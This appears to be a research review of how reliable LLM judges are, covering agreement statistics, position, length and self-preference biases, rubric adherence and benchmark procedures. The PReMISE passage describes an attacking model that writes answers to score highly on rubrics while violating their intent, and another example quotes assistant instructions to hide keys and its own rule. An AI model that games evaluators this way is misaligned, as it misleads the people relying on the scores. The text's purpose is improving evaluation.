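| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.083 | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.125 | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.192 | 36.7% |

On MT-Bench, kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 points lower than raw agreement for every judge, and much of that gap arises because the raw figures exclude ties. Correcting for chance agreement alone would produce a smaller gap. If a judge and a person each pick either of two answers half the time, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, well above the best judge's 0.51. If ties are a third, equally common verdict, the same agreement gives 0.78. On RewardBench, where one answer is always better, the gap was only 6 to 21 points,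 roughly what the formula for two answers predicts.

The study's advice to report kappa is still sound. GPT-4 became famous as a judge for agreeing with people 85% of the time, but developers need to know how ties were handled to interpret such a figure.

The ranking of the judges depends heavily on the test. The abstract reports shifts of up to 14 places, but the full table shows one of 15. Llama 3.3 70B falls from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th. Much of this instability comes from MT-Bench, where all 21 kappas lie between 0.38 and 0.51 and a difference of 0.01 can move a judge by more than one place. On JudgeBench, the kappas range from 0.27 to 0.88. MT-Bench votes are therefore a poor basis for choosing between good judges.

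Two judges were very repeatable but also strongly biased. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement between repeated runs, the highest of the judges tested, but it also had the strongest position bias and chose one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for repeatability and 0.125 for position bias. Norman and colleagues call this the consistency-bias paradox. It arises because a judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdicts every time.

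Position bias has become small in the best judges but remains a problem in many others, and harder questions often make it worse. When the order of the answers was swapped, the typical judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench items and 17% of pairs in JudgeBench, the harder test. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

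Norman and colleagues propose a minimum set of checks before anyone relies on a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Run comparisons in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times, with randomness at its minimum and no reuse of stored replies.
4. Use at least two test sets, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
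5. If repeatability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

With MT-Bench and JudgeBench, three runs in both orders come to about 16,400 verdicts per judge, which most developers can afford. The position bias in the second check measures only a judge's overall leaning towards the first or second answer. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict on 18.1% of MT-Bench items after a swap, but its position bias was only 0.020 because the changes in the two directions almost cancelled out. The protocol should therefore include the share of changed verdicts, which the study also measured. It also has no check for self-preference, so a judge could pass all five steps while favouring its own answers.

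### Has length bias disappeared?

Norman and colleagues found very little length bias in the 21 judges they tested. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict was below 0.011. They suggest that developers no longer need to give this bias much attention in ordinary pairwise comparisons, but they tested only one judge prompt and warn against applying the result to other rubrics and tasks.

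A near-zero correlation between answer length and a judge's preference is also a questionable sign of fairness, because fuller answers are often better and a fair judge would then choose the longer answer more often than not. The padded lists of 2023 were a cleaner test of length bias because the extra text added nothing.

Other studies from 2026 still find that judges favour longer answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports length bias in three of the four judges it examined. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight recent models rank one another's answers to doctors' questions. After adjusting for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared in the prompt, they found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight on average. Longer answers may deserve some of that advantage, but Ansari and colleagues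 cite a 2026 experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers still received high scores when paired with unrelated questions. Length bias has probably weakened since 2023, but benchmark designers still need to test for it with their own prompt and questions.

### Self-preference in current judges

A judge that prefers its own answers may simply be right. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the judges as a group also ranked it first by a wide margin. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

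rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

Eight models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. This rank bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

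Without the rubric, the bias was almost unchanged, at 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. Naming the author of each answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on another sample, so hiding names does little to prevent this bias. The bias was smaller in simulated conversations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

The size of a judge's bias toward its own answers also depends on how researchers measure it. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower out of 5 than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher because it marked other models' answers even more strictly.

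This study shows that models rate their own answers more highly than other models do, but it does not show that the other models' ratings are right. A model that has learned something false about a drug may include the error in an answer and then, as the judge, mark it as correct. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the paper appeared, so the study had no outside standard against which to check the ratings.

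Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to remove this kind of error. They took questions on which a judge had itself given an inferior answer and measured how likely it was to prefer that answer to a better one. They then replaced its answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge was just as likely to choose the replacement, the cause was difficulty with the question rather than self-preference. Across 16 mostly older models, such difficulty accounted for about 90% of the apparent bias. On AlpacaEval questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of winning, of which 6.8 percentage points remained after the comparison. For Gemma-2-9B, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained.

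Writing style may explain part of the remaining self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and then grade one another's selections. The models wrote no text, so the selections had no writing style. The researchers found no overall self-preference after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

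In that experiment, judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to another language model, whether or not the label was true. Ansari and colleagues had found no such increase when they revealed the models' names, perhaps because a name is a less direct sign that the answer is the judge's own. Hiding authorship is easy and avoids the effect of such labels, even if it leaves most of the bias in place.

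Judges can also favour answers from related models. Awuni and colleagues tested the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, with no judge grading its own output. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, so the two families showed a similar bias. If bias is measured instead by how much more a judge supports its own family than the others, Qwen appears biased by 16 points and Yi not at all, but this is mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

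Judges gave answers from their own model family an average advantage of 6.7 percentage points across the four families, and adjusting for human verdicts on the answers did not reduce it. Familiar wording seems to be part of the cause. Judges assigned about twice as much probability to each word or word fragment in their own family's answers as in other families' answers, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

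The models in this study are old, but an effect this large could change the rankings on a leaderboard. In the AlpacaEval 2 top ten that Awuni and colleagues examined, eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were smaller than 6.7 points.

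## Do judges follow the rubric they are given?

A judge can reach the same verdict as a person without using the criteria in its prompt. Suppose a rubric covers only factual accuracy, but the judge picks the more fluent of two answers. If that answer is also the accurate one, the verdict counts as correct in a test of agreement with people. Researchers therefore need a separate test of whether the stated criteria produced the verdict. This matters most to developers who edit a rubric and expect the scores to change.

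### Do the criteria explain the overall verdict?

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard's 500 difficult requests. They used their own rubric, with five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judge compared each answer with a baseline answer on every criterion, considered how much each criterion should count for that kind of question, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers converted all six verdicts into scores from 1 to 5 and looked for the weights that best predicted the overall score:

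overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

If the judge simply averaged its five scores, this equation would fit perfectly. The unexplained share measures how far it falls short:

unexplained share = (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

Suppose a judge gives four answers overall scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the equation predicts 1.5, 1.5, 4.5 and 4.5. The squared errors add up to 1 and the squared distances from the mean score of 3 add up to 10, so the equation leaves 10% of the variation in the scores unexplained. The unexplained share was much larger for the real judges.

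| Judge | Unexplained share of the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

One reply is that a good overall verdict need not be a sum of the scores on each criterion. A program that doesn't run is useless however well its author explains it, and safety matters more in a question about medicines than in one about sorting a list. Feuer and colleagues partly allowed for this by basing the figures in the table on a more flexible equation, in which one criterion can change the effect of another. It explained only two to four percentage points more of the variation in verdicts than the simple equation. It still used the same weights for every question, although the judges had been instructed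 to adapt them, so some of the unexplained variation may be good judgement.

That is unlikely to account for 90%, because GPT-4o-mini had the same instructions and its criterion scores explained almost three quarters of its verdicts. Formatting may be part of the problem, because the software recorded "no preference" whenever it could not find a verdict in the judge's reply. All four judges are also small or old, so the figures are weak evidence about the best judges of 2026.

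A low unexplained share would not prove that a judge had followed the rubric either, because the judge could have formed a general impression first and then chosen five scores to match. Feuer and colleagues found signs of this. The rank correlation between scores was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. The five criteria behaved almost like a single factor, so the separate scores added little information.

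Some correlation between criteria is natural, since a capable model tends to write answers that are both correct and complete. Human graders' marks also correlate, partly because a grader's general impression can influence the mark for each criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this for 12 judges grading essays. The raw correlations between criteria were similar for the judges (0.48 to 0.79) and for trained human raters (0.54 to 0.74), but much of this correlation reflected real differences between the essays. After a statistical adjustment for those differences, the average correlation was 0.26 for the judges. For the human raters, it ranged from almost zero on one set of essays to about 0.26 on another.

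Newer judges can also separate criteria to some extent. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 grade the 1,600 news summaries in SummEval on four criteria, one at a time. G-Eval had been tested on the same collection and criteria. For each criterion, they then searched the models' internal activity for features, which are patterns that were active mainly on summaries experts had rated highly or mainly on those they had rated poorly. The sets of features for the four criteria overlapped, but differed more than chance variation in the sample would explain. Crowdworkers who had graded the same summaries used the four criteria almost interchangeably.

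A simple statistical model using a few dozen of these features usually matched the experts' ratings better than the judge's own score did. The judges had evidently detected differences that their scores did not reflect. However, the statistical model was trained on the experts' ratings, so it may also have learned the experts' grading habits, which the judges were not given.

### How accurately do judges mark single criteria?

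HealthBench and similar benchmarks calculate their scores from marks on individual criteria instead of from an overall verdict, so the scores can only be as good as those marks.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested such marks on 3,486 items, each with a request, a model's answer and one criterion. The criteria, all written or checked by people, came from existing tests of instruction following. Four judges first marked each answer against its whole checklist, and the team discarded every criterion on which the judges agreed. The same judges then marked the remaining criteria one at a time, and the 2,034 items on which they now agreed became the easy set. For the rest, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 items on which these two models agreed became the hard set.

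The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. A judge that guesses, or marks every criterion as met, scores 50%. GPT-4o, a common judge in tests of instruction following, scored 84.4% on the easy set but 55.97% on the hard set. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-5.1 72.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%.

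o3's first place means little because it helped to set the labels. When people checked 160 items from both sets, they agreed with 85.0% of the labels, so differences between judges near the top may partly reflect errors in the labels. The hard set also contains only criteria that repeatedly divided judges. Accuracy on an ordinary checklist should be considerably higher.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) introduced RuVerBench, which covers 1,615 criteria for research reports and 843 for coding agents. Two groups of human annotators labelled every item independently, agreed on 90.4%, and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The judge of a coding agent reads a record of everything the agent did, which averages 49,400 tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 7,100 for a report.

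| Judge | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

These figures are balanced accuracies. The best judges come close to the human annotators, whose first labels helped determine the final labels. A small model such as Qwen3.5-9B is nearly as good on reports but much worse on the long records of coding agents.

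The judges' two main kinds of mistake were accepting partial evidence as full success and adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. In one condensed example, a coding assistant has secret instructions never to reveal passwords or keys and not to mention this rule. A user asks for a payment key, and the assistant refuses, citing the rule. The criterion is that the assistant must not quote or paraphrase its secret instructions. The judge marks it as met because the key stayed secret, although the assistant had disclosed the rule.

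Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check. Judges do worse where people disagree. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three of this autumn's cheaper judges on HealthBench criteria. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the majority of physicians in 79.6% of cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 76.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 70.4%.

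Criteria with several levels are even harder to apply. On essays by learners of English, the same three judges chose the same level as the human raters in only 14% to 30% of cases, while one human rater matched the others in 51%. The human raters put 36% of their marks in the top two levels, and none of the three judges put more than about 4% there. Rounding explains some of the gap, because almost half of the average human marks fell exactly between two levels and the researchers rounded them up.

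On all seven test sets with graded levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters also followed conventions that were not in the judges' rubric. If that explains the gap, the judges may have applied the written rubric more literally than the raters did, and their lower agreement with the raters would not mean that they had ignored it.

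### Faults in the rubric

The wording of a criterion can be enough to predict a judge's likely verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had Qwen2.5-7B mark four models' answers against about 43,000 HealthBench criteria. They then trained a small classifier to predict those marks from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers.

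Being able to predict many marks from the criteria alone could be harmless, since a criterion that demands an exact dose is harder to meet than one that asks for general advice. The researchers therefore tested whether the judge's marks changed when the answer did. For each of 493 criteria, they had another model write one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge marked both answers correctly in only 37.7% of the pairs, gave both the same mark in 44.4%, and got both wrong in 17.8%.

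They also kept the answers and reversed the criteria. The mark changed for 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. This test is less convincing because an answer can fail both versions. For example, an answer that doesn't mention hospitals meets neither "recommends going to hospital" nor "advises against going to hospital". In most of the unchanged cases, the judge had marked both versions as unmet. The first test is better evidence of a real fault, but the judge was a small model from 2024, and the study did not test whether stronger judges behave the same way.

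The mark a judge gives a criterion can also depend on which other criteria are in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference and tests it by grading a criterion alone and then with the others, grading it in smaller and larger sets, changing the order, and adding criteria from unrelated conversations. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave 88.7% of criteria the same mark alone and in a group. But all the marks stayed the same in only 36% of conversations, because a conversation with as many as ten criteria fails this test if a single mark changes. Repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time, so randomness explains little of these changes.

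Interference grew with the number of criteria. On ResearchQA, with marks from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's marks moved by an average of 0.20 points when it graded two criteria together and 0.36 when it graded eight. In an example from another dataset, a judge gave an answer 3 out of 5 for factuality when it graded that criterion alone, on the grounds that the idea was accurate but had no source. When it graded three criteria together, it gave the same answer 2 out of 5 for factuality because it found no factual evidence at all.

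The mark a judge gives when it grades a criterion separately is not necessarily the right one. The study used GPT-4.1's marks as an outside reference on HealthBench. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B agreed with that reference more often when they graded the criteria together, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B agreed with it slightly more often when they graded them separately. Interference shows that a mark depends on something other than the answer and its criterion, but deciding which mark is more accurate requires further evidence.

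The third problem is that small changes to a rubric can alter what a judge measures. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) kept the judges fixed and changed only the rubric. They had a model list the differences between answers that people had preferred and rejected, and merged thousands of these into 20 general criteria. With the criteria that distinguished the most pairs, judges predicted people's preferences 65.0% of the time. But some of those criteria were poor guides to preference. Length, for example, can differ in many pairs even though people prefer the longer answer only half the time. When they kept only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher, accuracy rose to 68.6%. One smaller judge, Qwen3-32B, did better with no rubric.

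In a separate experiment, an attacking model read each criterion and wrote answers meant to score well while violating its purpose. With the original rubric, 46.4% of these answers both scored at least 7 out of 10 and contained a violation that a second model confirmed. Roy and colleagues then added limits on when a criterion applied, caps on scores, and descriptions of what not to reward. This lowered the rate to 36.0%, and agreement between judges fell only slightly, from an alpha of 0.531 to 0.519. The exact rates are uncertain because, in a sample, human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the violations that the second model reported. The edits did not improve accuracy in predicting preferences, which stayed at about 65%.

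A poorly chosen requirement can make a judge's scores misleading. When Haldar and colleagues compared judges with experts on fluency, agreement was worse than chance, with an alpha of −0.42 for Gemma 3 and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5. They suspect that their rubric partly caused this, because it required text without formatting problems and every summary in the collection was in lower case.

### What helps, and what it costs

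Pan and colleagues tested two remedies, separately and together, on a sample of their items. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Procedure | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, no reasoning | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole checklist, reasoning first | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One criterion at a time, no reasoning | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One criterion at a time, reasoning first | 77.4% | 82.2% |

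Using both remedies also made scores depend less on the choice of judge. When three judges marked the same model's answers, its score ranged from 55% to 80% without either remedy and from 62% to 74% with both.

Grading each criterion separately means that a rubric with ten criteria requires ten requests instead of one, but the cost need not rise tenfold. Rao and Callison-Burch recorded prices between 1.2 and 1.8 times as high as for grading whole rubrics. Their texts were fairly short, though, and sending a coding agent's long record again for every criterion could add much more. Peng and colleagues found that putting four or five criteria in one request lowered every judge's accuracy on coding agents, often by more than ten points, but made little difference on research reports. A benchmark of reports could therefore save money by grading criteria in small groups.

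Having judges reason before giving a mark raised their accuracy by 6.7 to 9.0 points in the table above, but it takes longer and costs more because they write more text. More reasoning is not always worth the extra cost. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, setting the judges to high effort cost 1.2 to 2.1 times as much as the default setting, and the judges still repeated the same confident errors.

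**Repeated votes.** A judge can mark the same criterion several times and keep the majority verdict. Peng and colleagues found that three to five votes gave most of the benefit, at roughly three to five times the price of one. More votes cannot correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Rao and Callison-Burch found no panel of different judges that was clearly more accurate than its best member.

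**Edited instructions and rubrics.** A stricter judge prompt that demanded explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy in judging coding agents by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so developers have to test each change with the judge they plan to use. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects an answer on each line of a checklist, because these rates show which lines need rewriting. Grading with a rewritten line costs about the same as before, but finding the faulty lines requires correct labels. RuVerBench's 2,458 labels took about 500 hours of skilled work, or 12 minutes each.

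## How far are criteria and procedures standardised across benchmarks?

The main benchmarks differ from one another much more than the slightly edited rubrics that Roy and colleagues tested, because each benchmark's designers chose their own criteria, scales, judges and scoring formulas.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | AlpacaEval 2 | PandaLM | Arena-Hard | WildBench (WB-Score) | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
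| Criteria | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, detail | General account of a good answer | Quality, relevance | Correctness, conciseness, clarity, following instructions, comprehensiveness, formality | Helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity, errors, missing information | 5–10 checklist questions per task | About ten per conversation |
| Defined? | No | Briefly | No | Not in the judge prompt | Partly | By the checklist | Yes, for each conversation |
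| Scale | 1 to 10 | Better answer | Probability of preference | Better answer or tie | Five verdicts | 1 to 10, with descriptions | Met or unmet, worth −10 to +10 points |
| Ties | Equal scores | Not allowed | Not offered | Allowed | Allowed | Equal scores | Equal scores |
| Answer order | One answer at a time | Random | Random | Both orders | Both orders | One answer at a time | One answer at a time |
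| Reference answer | For 30 of 80 conversations | None | None | Judge writes one after its verdict | Judge writes its own first | None | None |
| Baseline | None | Davinci003 | GPT-4 Turbo | None | GPT-4, then o3-mini | None | None |
| Judge | GPT-4 | Pool of 13 annotators | GPT-4 Turbo | PandaLM-7B or 70B | GPT-4 Turbo, then Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4.1 |
| Final score | Mean of 160 grades | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate | Wins, losses and ties | Win rate from weighted verdicts | Mean of (grade − 5) × 2 | Points earned / positive points |

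Helpfulness, accuracy and relevance appear often in the general lists of criteria, partly because later prompts borrowed from earlier ones. MT-Bench, for example, kept all four from the Vicuna team's prompt and added depth and creativity.

The benchmarks' grading criteria conflict over length. MT-Bench favours depth and detail. Arena-Hard, also from LMSYS, favours concision but also has the judge look for missing information. PandaLM's criteria include both conciseness and comprehensiveness, so the judge has to weigh one against the other. AlpacaEval's prompt doesn't mention length, but its software corrects for length after the judging.

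Benchmarks with a rubric for each question also differ in how they apply it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes three choices: how finely the judge grades each criterion, whether it writes a critique before or after the verdict, and whether it grades the criteria together or separately. The judge commonly grades each criterion separately, writing a critique and then a verdict of "true" or "false".

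### One question under four procedures

*HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Stanford University, gives two answers to the question of how to get rid of the smell in gym shoes. Answer A, at 122 characters, suggests washing the shoes with a mild detergent and letting them air dry, or using a deodoriser or spray. Answer B, at about 1,800 characters, gives seven pieces of advice, including using baking soda and alternating between two pairs. Both answers are correct, apart from B's doubtful claim that freezing the shoes helps to kill bacteria.

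The grades below are invented to show how four procedures could treat this pair.

- **MT-Bench** grades each answer separately. Both are accurate and relevant, but B has more depth and detail, so B might get 9 and A 7.
- **PandaLM** compares the answers in both orders. Conciseness favours A and comprehensiveness favours B. If the judge chooses a different answer after the swap, the result is a tie.
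- **WildBench's pairwise score** can include a length rule. Suppose A comes from a baseline model, the judge finds B slightly better, and the limit is 500 extra characters. B is over 1,600 characters longer, so its win becomes a tie. If the judge finds B much better, B still wins.
- **HealthBench's formula** depends on what the rubric's writer includes. Suppose an answer gets 5 points for a way to clean the shoes, 5 for a product that removes odours, and 5 for advice on stopping the smell from returning. B scores 15/15 and A scores 10/15. If the writer replaces the last criterion with "takes under ten seconds to read", A scores 15/15 and B 10/15.

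B can therefore win, tie or lose, although the answers stay the same and no judge has broken its rules.

### How much does the procedure matter?

*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a study presented at the NAACL conference, tested the procedures of three benchmarks on the same 1,030 pairs of answers, all with human labels. Some pairs came from MT-Bench, some from LLMBar, and some were summaries written to detailed requests. The study first tested 38 models with a plain prompt that asked which answer was better and gave a few rules about format and bias. Their accuracy ranged from 49.6%, about the same as guessing, to 85.7%.

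They then gave 25 open models and GPT-4o the procedures of AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench. The table shows accuracy, averaged over both answer orders.

| Procedure | 25 open models, all pairs | GPT-4o, all pairs | GPT-4o, MT-Bench pairs | GPT-4o, hardest LLMBar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 66.2% | 85.7% | 79.8% | 84.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 64.8% | 83.0% | 83.2% | 78.8% |
| WildBench | 64.0% | 82.2% | 84.0% | 75.5% |
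| AlpacaEval | 59.4% | 81.1% | 83.7% | 70.2% |

None of the benchmark procedures beat the plain prompt on average. With GPT-4o, all three did better than the plain prompt on the MT-Bench pairs, whose labels record people's general preferences, but worse on the hardest LLMBar pairs, which include polished answers that don't follow the instruction. The plain prompt also had an advantage because the researchers who made LLMBar wrote it. WildBench's checklists cover only its own tasks, so this test probably left out its main feature. The test measured accuracy on single pairs, while the benchmarks are meant to rank whole models.

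Liu and colleagues also compared 15 procedures from earlier research. Having the judge first write a few criteria for each question raised the open models' average accuracy from 66.2% to 67.1%. Having it grade general aspects such as accuracy and fluency lowered the average to 63.6% with a separate request for each aspect and to 60.8% with all of them in one request. On the hardest LLMBar pairs, the version with separate requests scored 42.3%, compared with 53.5% for the plain prompt. A fixed list of qualities may lead the judge to give less weight to what the user asked for.

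The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of procedure. The models' ranking under the plain prompt correlated at 0.983 with their ranking by average accuracy over all 15 procedures. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) varied the prompt and the scale for ten recent reasoning models and also found that the model was the largest source of variation. Their judges rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences and checked whether answers were accurate, so the study does not show how much the prompt matters when a judge grades a long, open-ended answer.

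On MT-Bench, the procedure clearly affects how reliable the scores are. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measures reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects consistent differences between models. With a single judge, adding questions can raise reliability only as far as

ceiling = V(models) / (V(models) + V(models × judges))

V(models) is the variation between models averaged over judges, and V(models × judges) is the variation that arises because different judges favour different models. MT-Bench's ceiling was 0.623 with a generic rubric and 0.798 with its own procedure, so V(models × judges) fell from about 60% of V(models) to about 25%.

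The highest reliability a set of questions can reach also depends on which judges are included. None of the four sets tested could reach the usual standard of reliability with nine judges, one of them old and another deliberately weak, but three could with six current judges. Adding a judge can also help more than adding questions. Two judges reached a reliability of 0.75 with 30 questions, while one judge needed 77.

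### The same criteria for people and models

HELM Instruct scores responses on five criteria: helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. Completeness and conciseness have separate scores, so neither detail nor brevity has to take priority. For each criterion, the grader chooses one of five written options, which correspond to scores from 1 to 5.

Zhang and colleagues used these questions to grade four models on seven sets of instructions, six of them from AlpacaEval's sources. The graders were GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and crowdworkers from two platforms. All saw the same questions and options, but the crowdworkers also received guidelines and graded examples.

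GPT-4's answers came first in 10 of the 20 rankings, one for each combination of criterion and grader. Their main strengths were helpfulness and completeness. Claude v1.3 had the highest average for understandability and harmlessness, though often by a narrow margin. A single overall score would not show this difference.

Graders using the same scale still gave different scores. On individual answers, correlations between kinds of grader ranged from 0.48 to 0.72. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.66 with one group of crowdworkers and 0.56 with the other. When the researchers averaged scores over whole sets of instructions, these two correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.90. As with pairwise judges, averages were much more dependable than individual grades.

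Graders disagreed most about conciseness and understandability. The two judges gave most answers full marks for understandability, where people were stricter, but both judges were stricter than people about conciseness. The crowdworkers' extra guidelines may explain part of the disagreement, but the result suggests that benchmarks with identical criteria could still produce different scores.

### Autorubric and other shared software

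Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present free software that represents many kinds of rubric in one format. They observe that existing benchmarks each use a single type of scale, such as ratings, pairwise choices or yes/no checklists. An Autorubric rubric can combine met-or-unmet criteria with criteria that have ordered levels or unordered categories. Each level or category has a fixed value between 0 and 1, and each criterion has a positive or negative weight. If any weights are positive, Autorubric uses HealthBench's formula, multiplying each weight by the value of the judge's choice, but raises negative results to 0. If two replies score 80% and −20%, HealthBench averages them to 30%, while Autorubric would count the second as zero and get 40%. Two benchmarks with the same rubric and judge can therefore report different results if they treat negative scores differently.

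Autorubric also lets the judge mark a criterion as impossible to assess. Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points. An answer meets the first and misses the second, and the judge cannot assess the third. If the software skips that criterion, the answer scores 5/8, or 63%. If the software counts it as zero, the answer scores 5/10, or 50%. Users can also choose how to combine the verdicts of several judges. If two of three judges mark a criterion as met, it passes by majority vote but fails if the verdict must be unanimous. Autorubric records these settings, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

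Standardising the criteria does not guarantee that different judges will agree. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three research agents on ResearcherBench, which has 65 questions and 931 weighted criteria. Gemini Deep Research scored 69% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 81% with Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's agent scored 62% and 77% with the same two judges. Both judges ranked Gemini Deep Research first, but its lead was statistically significant only with Claude as the judge.

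A further difficulty is that a judge may apply some standard criteria less accurately than others. In a test set of 100 chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash gave the correct label for factual accuracy 87% of the time. On response length, it recognised 70% of the answers labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too long. Adding "conciseness" to every benchmark's rubric would have little effect if the judge cannot recognise a wordy answer.

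More general programs, such as Inspect and Moonshot, standardise how evaluations run. They include many public benchmarks and handle model requests, errors and records in the same way for each. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends such programs. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with institutes in nine countries and the European Union. Users can still change the judge, as when Inspect Evals used GPT-4o-mini to grade a rerun of HealthBench.

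*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner and colleagues, 2026), cited in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), proposes a shared format for evaluation results and a community collection of them. A shared format would make differences in procedure easier to find but would not remove them.

### Can statistics put different scores on one scale?

Examiners have long had to compare students who took different versions of a test. Item response theory does this by estimating the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

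P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ × (θ − β)))

Here θ is the student's ability, β is the question's difficulty, and γ is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. If two versions of the test share some questions, those questions connect the two scales.

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, applied this to judges that rank search results. A judge can order the documents for one search, but its scores for another search may be on a different scale. The researchers therefore had the judge also check every document against the same five yes/no criteria. The easiest criterion to meet was being on topic (β = −2.57, γ = 1.17), and the hardest was treating the topic in depth (β = 4.12, γ = 0.69). Directly answering the question was in between (β = 0.71). By the formula, a document with an ability of 0.71 has a 98% chance of being on topic,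 a 50% chance of answering directly, and a 9% chance of treating the topic in depth, whatever the search.

The shared criteria raised the correlation between a search's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795, without changing the order of documents within each search. A similar method could make scores comparable across questions in a chat benchmark if some criteria apply to every question.

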